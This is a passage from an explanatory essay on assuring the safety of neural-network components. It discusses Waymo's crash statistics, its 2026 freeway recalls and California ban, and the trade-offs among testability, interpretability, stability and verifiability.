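| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury after one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These reductions are too large to be due to chance, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo adjusted the human injury rate upward to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would still be 74%.

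An independent study gives some further support. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also says it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. The comparison is still strong evidence that Waymo's fleet injured far fewer people on these streets than human drivers would have. Determining whether past use reduced injuries doesn't require understanding the network.

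### The freeway recalls

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven few miles on freeways. In April and May 2026, 13 of them drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed the software to better recognise and prioritise these zones. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had installed the update on all its driverless cars by 29 June.

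The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that days later three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

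California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Another Waymo car had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing freeway traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. That problem still had no fix at the end of November, so the cars stayed off freeways.

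Waymo says that none of the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes involved a collision or injury, so they would not have raised its count of injury crashes even if that count had included freeways. A car can drive past construction workers at speed many times before it hits one, and none of those earlier passes would appear in a record of injuries.

### What no record can cover

Before its first release, a module has no record of public use. Waymo acknowledges this, and says it uses a safety case and pre-release tests to decide whether a new version is ready, then uses the crash record after release to check whether that process worked.

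An update creates a similar gap. Waymo's figures combine many software versions, because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for each. Three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles is about one per 90 million miles. If an update doubled this rate, the fleet would drive an average of 45 million miles before the first such crash, which would take nine weeks at five million miles a week, and a single crash wouldn't prove that the rate had changed. The mathematics of failure-free testing leads to the same difficulty.

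The third gap is conditions the cars haven't driven in. Waymo notes that its cities have hardly any snow, so neither its own figures nor those for human drivers cover driving in snow. Freeways were another such condition. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to freeways. A low average crash rate can't show that the cars have these specific abilities.

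London's own condition, that a system should do only what someone has validated, leads to much the same conclusion. Under that condition, Waymo's record supports continued driving on similar streets but provides little evidence about safety on freeways. An assessor who wants to approve something new still has to rely on tests, and therefore on testability and stability.

### What each property costs

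A team can't simply maximise all four properties, because improving one often worsens another or reduces accuracy. The experiments described earlier give some idea of how large these losses are.

| Improvement | Measured gain | Cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance to small attacks on ImageNet | 46.7% accuracy under attack | 8.5 points of ordinary accuracy on average | Bunzel |
| More meaningful concept scores for birds | Each score limited to a 33-pixel patch | Accuracy fell from 72% to 43% | Saralajew and colleagues |
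| Ensembles of ten networks | Disagreement after retraining fell from 10.7% to 2.9% | Ten networks to run | Summers and Dinneen |
| A narrower network that is easier to verify | Undecided images fell from 14.3% to 6.6% | 1.9 points of accuracy | Kaulen |

These properties can conflict with each other. Replacing one network with an ensemble of ten improves training stability, but an engineer then has ten networks to understand, and a verifier has ten times as many units to check. For networks as small as those for ACAS Xu, that means 3,000 units instead of 300, and the worst case grows from $2^{300}$ to $2^{3000}$ linear problems.

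Training stability can also conflict with improvement, because protecting the old detector's behaviour can make it harder to learn from new images.

Some improvements help two properties at once. For example, certified training makes outputs more stable and makes that stability easier to prove. Interpretability doesn't always reduce accuracy. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model of pneumonia risk that was about as accurate as the complex methods they compared it with, although its inputs were measurements and diagnoses rather than pixels.

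### Which property matters most?

The answer depends on what the module does and on what other evidence the team can get.

For a low-dimensional controller, such as one that sets braking force from speed and distance, implementation transparency matters most. Engineers can write the requirement as an inequality and prove that the network meets it. The proof may still not apply to the program in the car, because of rounding, a later conversion or a wrong assumption about the sensors. If the team can trace the requirement through the proof to the deployed program, it gains little from also understanding the network's individual units.

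For a camera detector, testability matters most. Nobody can write its full specification, proofs cover only small changes to particular images, and explanations are unreliable as evidence that a fault is absent. The safety case therefore depends on whether the tests would expose a detector that misses wheelchair users or people in rain at dusk. Training stability matters almost as much for a manufacturer that updates its software often, because it determines how many of those tests the team has to repeat.

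For a diagnostic aid that uses clinical measurements, interpretability is the property most worth requiring. A doctor usually has time to question the advice and knows enough to doubt a rule that says asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. If a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one, the hospital has little reason to choose the opaque one. An aid that reads X-rays is more like the camera detector, because a heat map gives the doctor much less to question than a rule does. For this kind of aid, the hospital should prioritize tests on its own patients and scanners, and a trial that measures whether patients do better when doctors use the aid.
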